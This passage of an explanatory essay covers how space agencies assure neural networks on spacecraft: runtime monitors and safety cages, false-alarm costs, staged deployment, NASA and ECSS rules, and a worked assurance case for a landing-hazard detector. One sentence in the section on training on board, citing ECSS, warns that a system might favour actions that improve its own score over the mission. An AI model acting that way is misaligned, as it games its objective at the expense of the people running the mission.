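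The network's errors can also distort a conventional calculation used to check it. In the handbook's example of one spacecraft approaching another, a network estimates the distance from images. A Kalman filter, which combines a model of the motion with measurements over time, calculates the range in which that estimate should fall, so a sudden jump would be detected. But if the filter also used the network's estimates as measurements, a slowly growing error could shift the expected range along with it, which independent measurements would prevent.

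### What a false alarm costs

A monitor that checks a spacecraft every second makes about 31.6 million checks a year. If each check has a one in a million chance of a false alarm, the monitor will raise about 32 false alarms a year. During a 20-minute engine burn, the same monitor makes 1,200 checks and has a 0.12 percent chance of raising a false alarm.

The rare false alarm during the burn may still be the more serious problem, because an unnecessary switch to safe mode at that point could end the mission. In the quiet part of a voyage, the same switch wastes observing time and creates work on the ground. Engineers therefore can't choose an alarm threshold from the error rate alone, and may need different thresholds for different phases of the flight.

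Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the monitor acts, but this delays the response to a real failure. They can also switch the safety cage on only when the spacecraft needs it, as ECSS suggests for the final approach to a docking, but the cage then depends on the distance sensor that switches it on. A filter usually makes false alarms less disruptive, since it may only slow an approach that was already safe. Hobbs and colleagues favour such small corrections because safe mode effectively stops the mission.

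### New versions after launch

Engineers already send neural networks to spacecraft in flight. Advanced Space (2024), a US company, uploaded one to CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft near the Moon, to design manoeuvres. The first test failed because of an incorrect file path. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre on board and a separate safety check validated it. The company does not report that the spacecraft then carried out the manoeuvre.

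Advanced Space also used CAPSTONE to run a network that classifies navigation problems. The test used one simulated example of each of nine classes, and all nine outputs precisely matched the expected values. This is good evidence that the network ran correctly on the flight computer, but it shows little about how well the network would classify real problems near the Moon, because the training data and test inputs both represented spacecraft in Earth orbit.

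ECSS recommends introducing a new version gradually. In shadow deployment, the new version runs alongside the old one, which stays in control, and engineers compare their outputs. In canary deployment, the new version handles a small share of the cases, and engineers increase that share if it does well. Suppose a rover takes 100 pictures a day and engineers want 299 results without an error, enough to put the failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. In shadow mode, the new version could process that many pictures in three days. If it handled only 5 percent of the pictures, it would need 60 days. In both cases, someone has to determine the correct answers, which may mean sending many pictures to Earth. Canary deployment is also impossible for a landing, since a single event can't be divided between the two versions.

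Hobbs and colleagues expect learning after launch to develop in phases. Teams now generally train networks on the ground and don't update them in flight. Next, they may continue training on the ground with mission data and send periodic updates to the spacecraft. Training on board could follow if better algorithms or computers make it possible, but it would leave less time to test each new version before it took control. Hobbs and colleagues say their framework covers only the first two phases.

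ECSS advises against training models on board unless they are fairly simple. Training needs special computing resources, and engineers on Earth would need large amounts of data to check that the new version still did its old tasks as well. A system might also start to favour actions that produce data for improving its own score over actions that help the mission. ECSS prefers to send selected data to Earth and retrain there. It also recommends recording how often the network produces invalid outputs and how close it comes to the limits of the cage, so engineers can notice a decline before it causes a failure.

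Hobbs and colleagues expect that the safety of a network that learns on board would depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails. A guardrail like the filter that keeps a spacecraft 100 metres from its target does not depend on the network's weights, so its proof would still hold after any amount of retraining. But a watchdog like BetterNet relies on the meaning of values inside a particular network. Once training changes the weights, those values may no longer mean the same thing, and engineers would have to fit and test the watchdog again.

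## What space agencies accept as evidence

Someone has to decide whether the proofs, simulation results and flight data that engineers collect are enough to justify flying a system. NASA has binding rules for its software and separate advice on AI, while European projects have a handbook on machine learning. When ECSS published the handbook in November 2024, it noted that neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished standards for engineering and qualifying AI.

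### Which NASA rules are binding

NASA's main software rules are in a directive called NPR 7150.2. The current version, 7150.2D, took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027 (NASA, 2022). Projects must follow requirements that use the word "shall" but can decline the good practices marked by "should".

The directive divides software into six classes. Class A covers human-rated spacecraft, class B covers other spacecraft and large aircraft, and class F covers office computing. A project that does not meet a requirement for its class must record the risk and its reasons. Contractors, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, must follow the directive only as far as their contracts specify. A company that flies its own mission without a NASA contract does not have to follow it.

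A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, covers software assurance and software safety. NASA provides a checklist tool for choosing which revision B tasks apply to a project. The directive also requires the agency's safety chief to measure each NASA centre against the standard.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software engineering handbook, explains that AI must meet all the directive's requirements, including those on design, testing and version control. The training data and the network's weights are therefore part of the product, and the project must archive them as it would source code.

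NASA accepts that traditional code coverage, such as the MC/DC required for safety-critical code, does not apply to a neural network. Instead, it asks projects to show that each component of the network affects the output, though a component can do so by making the output wrong. This requirement resembles the neuron coverage measures that have proved a poor guide to faults.

### NASA's conditions for safety-critical AI

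The handbook topic is guidance. It recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses "until Agency policy evolves", unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and controls for the risks. NASA adds several further conditions:

- The project must develop a plan for building, training and testing the AI, and have it vetted.
- It must explain why it is using AI in a safety-critical role.
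- It must explain whether anything else will check the AI's actions.
- It must maintain human oversight and independent verification.

NASA sets the last condition because nobody yet has a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles. But no one on Earth can oversee a landing near Jupiter as it happens. NASA's list of oversight modes includes "out-of-loop", in which the system acts without a person, but the topic does not explain how this mode would satisfy the demand for human oversight. People could perhaps set limits before the flight and have a runtime filter enforce them.

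How far the recommendation applies to a robotic mission also depends on what the project classifies as safety-critical. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from a US professional society, calls deep-space probes mission-critical rather than safety-critical because a failure would not hurt anyone. It argues that they still need much the same level of assurance because the missions are long and expensive.

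NASA asks every project that uses AI for at least six documents:

1. An assessment of whether AI suits the task and how much error the task can tolerate.
2. A plan for evaluating the system in the laboratory and in use.
3. Reports on the origin and quality of the data.
4. A safety case covering hazards, safeguards, operating conditions and remaining risk.
5. An analysis of security threats, with results from people who tried to attack the system.
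6. A description of how the parts connect and how the project could replace the model or its supplier.

Some of this advice suits office tools better than spacecraft. For example, NASA tells projects to plan for changes in a supplier's prices, but those changes would hardly affect a frozen network on a spacecraft bound for Saturn.

### Data, uncertainty, drift and oversight

NASA's requests for evidence are sensible, but a deep-space mission would struggle to meet several of them.

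| Subject | What NASA asks for | Difficulty in deep space |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The source of every dataset, its quality, and how well it represents the conditions of use | Nobody may have real pictures of the destination |
| Uncertainty | Confidence figures that match how often the system is right, and rules for when it should decline to answer or ask a person | A person's answer may take hours to arrive |
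| Drift | Monitors with set thresholds, and criteria for retraining | A landing is over before anyone can retrain the network |
| Oversight | Limits on the system's authority, approval steps, and records of how often people override it | The crew may have no independent information |

NASA also asks teams to validate a network on data beyond the training and test sets. It warns that training on simulated data compounds errors, because the network is then a model of another model.

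One suggested way to check a model's uncertainty is to generate several answers and see whether they agree. This can work for a language model that samples its answers randomly, although the model may repeat the same mistake. The check is useless for a frozen image network, which always gives the same answer to the same picture.

NASA distinguishes two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as pictures getting darker as dust collects on a lens. Concept drift is a change in what the inputs mean. As a battery ages, for instance, the same voltage may correspond to less remaining charge. Data drift is easier to detect. Suppose the training pictures have an average brightness of 100 and individual pictures typically differ from it by 20. The average of 50 flight pictures should then differ from 100 by only about

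20 / √50 ≈ 2.8

An average of 110 would therefore clearly indicate that the pictures have changed, but someone would have to work out the correct answers to tell whether the network's answers had become worse.

Override records are also hard to interpret. A crew may rarely override an assistant because it is excellent or because they have stopped checking it.

NASA sets no acceptable error rate or minimum number of tests and leaves each project to choose its own thresholds. This gives projects the flexibility they need, but two teams could follow the same guidance and accept very different risks.

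A shorter NASA article, *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, justifies continuous testing on the grounds that AI systems keep learning after deployment. A frozen network does not keep learning, but continuous testing is still useful because the network's sensors and surroundings can change.

### Europe's handbook and a possible model from aviation

The ECSS machine learning handbook is supporting material, not a standard. ECSS says that its software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems, and that each project must define its own standards for AI. A network with frozen weights is also deterministic, so the difficulty comes from the learning.

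The handbook gives much more engineering detail than NASA's topic. It covers how to select, prepare and validate data, define the operating conditions, and train and test a model. It includes tests for networks optimised after training, for example by compressing them to fit a flight computer. It also covers software criticality and lists machine-learning failure modes for use in a standard failure analysis. For risks that remain, it recommends the safety cage.

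The ECSS handbook excludes category A software, the most critical, but NASA does describe a way for a project to get approval for safety-critical AI.

The ECSS handbook also concentrates on supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Its statement of scope does not mention reinforcement learning, which produced the networks that controlled InnoCube and the Astrobee robot. The training data for such networks come from a simulator, so advice about datasets only partly applies to them. Their engineers need guidance on how to check the simulator and the reward. The handbook does, however, discuss the robustness of vehicles controlled by neural networks.

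Aviation may eventually provide a model for space agencies. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983, a process standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. ARP6983 was still a draft when the ECSS handbook came out, and the handbook's diagram of an aviation assurance process comes from an earlier report, AIR6988.

A finished ARP6983 could give space projects a tested way to document data and training, but they would still lack an airline's operating experience. AIAA points out that airlines can spread the cost of certification across a whole fleet, whereas most exploration spacecraft are unique and engineers know their hazards from only a few earlier missions.

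### An assurance case for a landing-hazard detector

NASA's safety case is a form of assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim.

Suppose a lander is going to a moon that no spacecraft has visited up close. During the descent, a neural network with fixed weights marks boulders and steep slopes in camera images, and the lander steers to a clear spot. If a second program, a novelty detector, flags an image as unlike the training data, the lander goes to a fallback site chosen in advance from distant images.

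The project's main claim is that the chance of landing on a hazard is below 1 percent. The argument divides this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| On familiar terrain, the network leads the lander to a hazard in at most 1 descent in 1,000 | 2,995 simulated descents without a failure | The simulated pictures resemble real ones |
| On unfamiliar terrain, the novelty detector raises a flag 95 percent of the time | Tests on kinds of terrain left out of training | These kinds represent what the moon will look like |
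| The fallback site is safe 97 percent of the time | Distant images and landing simulations | The images reveal most hazards |
| The network in flight is the one that passed the tests | Tests on the flight computer and checks for memory errors | Radiation causes only errors that the checks can detect |

To combine the claims, the project also has to estimate how likely the terrain is to be unfamiliar, and how often the network fails there if nothing raises a flag. Suppose it estimates 10 percent and 20 percent. If the last claim in the table holds and the novelty detector raises no false alarms, the total risk is

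0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.0048

or about 0.5 percent, which meets the target. The project can then change one figure at a time to see which matter most:

| Change | Chance of landing on a hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The network is ten times as reliable on familiar terrain | 0.4% |
| Terrain is half as likely to be unfamiliar | 0.3% |
| The novelty detector catches only half of unfamiliar terrain | 1.2% |
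| Terrain is unfamiliar half the time | 2.0% |

The team would need about 30,000 simulated descents without a failure to show that the network is ten times as reliable on familiar terrain, and the total risk would hardly change. An orbiter that photographed the landing area first might reduce the risk more, since the team could then train and test the network on the real terrain.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the terrain left out of training represents what the moon will look like. If the team withholds six kinds of terrain and the detector flags all six, the zero-failure formula shows only that the miss rate is below 39 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At a miss rate of 39 percent, the total risk would be 1.1 percent and the claim would fail. Even this bound assumes that the six kinds are a random sample of possible terrains, but people chose them.

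The National Academies also find, more generally, that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions about novel inputs that nobody can check before deployment. They recommend that a separate verification team specify and collect its own test data, which would reveal some gaps in the developers' choices. For this lander, however, both teams would have to work from the same distant images.

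The National Academies also recommend that a system respond to uncertainty by acting cautiously and gathering more information. With enough spare propellant, the lander could hover and take another picture before committing to a site. In open-ended environments, they want developers to collect data on whatever is new and retrain the system. A rover team could do this over months, but a lander team could not, because the lander descends only once.

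In an assurance case, engineers have to write down what they are relying on, although this doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Schiaparelli's engineers believed that a sensor flag lasted 15 milliseconds. An assurance case would have listed that belief as an untested assumption, and a reviewer might have asked for a test.

### Is probability the right measure?

AIAA doubts that likelihood is a useful measure of risk for autonomous systems. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails because valves wear out, but a trained network may act drastically differently when the situation changes slightly. AIAA thinks engineers probably need another measure, and that one measure may not suit every system.

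I think this overstates the problem. The landing network may be deterministic, but nobody knows which pictures it will receive, so the share of possible pictures on which it fails is still a meaningful probability. Engineers can't estimate that share well, though, for a place they have never seen.

The scales agencies use can also hide large differences. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a NASA scale whose lowest likelihood category, "not likely", covers 0 to 20 percent. Fourteen tests without a failure would support a failure probability below 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. A landing network with 14 clean tests and one with 2,995 could therefore fall into the same category.

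More broadly, AIAA objects that current certification tries to prove safety when it should manage risk. Some required procedures take a lot of effort without measurably improving safety, and tracing requirements into a trained model and back may be impossible. AIAA recommends judging each procedure by its "return on assurance", or how much confidence it adds for its cost. By that standard, the lander's project should pay for the orbiter's pictures before another 27,000 simulations. A project can also reduce risk by restricting how people use a system, for example by landing only on ground that the orbiter has photographed.

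The National Academies are less optimistic about what such measures can achieve with current technology. They find that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training gives little weight to rare events. They also find that developers must redesign these components to maintain verified accuracy across all operating conditions.

### Readiness levels for autonomy and trust

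NASA has long rated the maturity of new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven on a mission. In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues, working in a group formed by NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, proposed the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels to supplement it. Their proposal has two scales, one for the autonomy and one for people's trust in it.

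| Level | Technology readiness | Autonomy readiness | Trust readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Experiments show that the main function works | An early prototype works in simple simulations | A tester finds it acceptable and understandable |
| 5 | Components work in a realistic setting | The algorithms run in real time on highly realistic inputs | An operator does so in simulation |
| 7 | A prototype works in its operating environment | A prototype works there or somewhere very similar, perhaps with runtime assurance | An operator does so in the operating environment |
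| 9 | The system succeeds on a mission | It succeeds in several programmes | All its operators do so across many conditions |

The autonomy scale adds useful requirements, including tests with off-nominal inputs at level 6 and stress tests of plausible off-nominal situations at level 8. Each level also covers how people will work with the system, which a team could easily neglect while improving the algorithm.

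Rating trust and readiness on separate scales helps a project team see when the two don't match. People may be overconfident in an immature system, or trust a mature one so little that a useful system never flies. But the Daphne experiment on accuracy and trust suggests that a high trust level is not evidence that a system works.

The proposal is still rough. Level 4 requires a "relatively small" but sufficient number of scenarios, without explaining how to decide what is sufficient. Level 7 repeats level 3's description of the software, which calls for early prototypes, even though level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. This looks like an editing mistake.

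Level 9 is also hard to reach for deep-space autonomy, because few missions use the same system. If engineers retrain a network, they have to decide how much of its rating still applies. Under a separate scale for machine learning, which Hobbs and colleagues summarise, a system returns to level 7 after any change prompted by monitoring or user feedback.

### Closing the trust gap

The trust gap, the cycle that keeps untested AI systems untested, affects all these rules and scales. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can't fully reproduce space on the ground, and that tests in orbit are expensive and can end in a collision. Few organisations will launch a prototype solely for testing.

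Agencies can get around this by waiting until a mission has met its main goals before using new software. NASA uploaded AEGIS, software that picks rocks to study, to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years after the rover landed on Mars. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and the software was part of Perseverance's primary mission.

Engineers can also make a test less dangerous. To test close flying, for example, they can keep two satellites 50 kilometres apart but shift the position data so that the software controls them as if they were 1 kilometre apart. This tests the manoeuvres, but if a neural network navigates by camera, the images would still show the other satellite as a distant speck.

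AIAA recommends pathfinder programmes, in which developers and certification authorities agree on new criteria for one class of system. It also recommends flying a simple version early, because the requirements at the start of a programme are never entirely right. Kerianne Hobbs led both AIAA's task force and the work on the readiness levels, so the two documents are not independent sources.

NASA has good reason to be cautious. A crew can't consent to a risk that nobody has measured, and it is too late to repair a network after a failed landing. Projects can still use AI to choose rocks or sort pictures under the recommendation.

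But success at those tasks is weak evidence that a network can recognise a safe landing site. The uncertain figures in the lander's assurance case depend on what the moon looks like, so a rule requiring firm evidence for them before any flight would be impossible to meet, because only a flight can provide that evidence. Keeping the network off the lander also carries a risk if the simpler alternative is to land without detecting the boulders.

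A project could fly the hazard detector in shadow mode while a conventional system lands the craft. Even one descent would show whether the real pictures resembled the simulated ones, but it would count as only one of the 299 trials needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate. For a crewed mission, cargo landers sent ahead to the same area could carry the detector, so that it would at least have been tried over that terrain before the crew landed.
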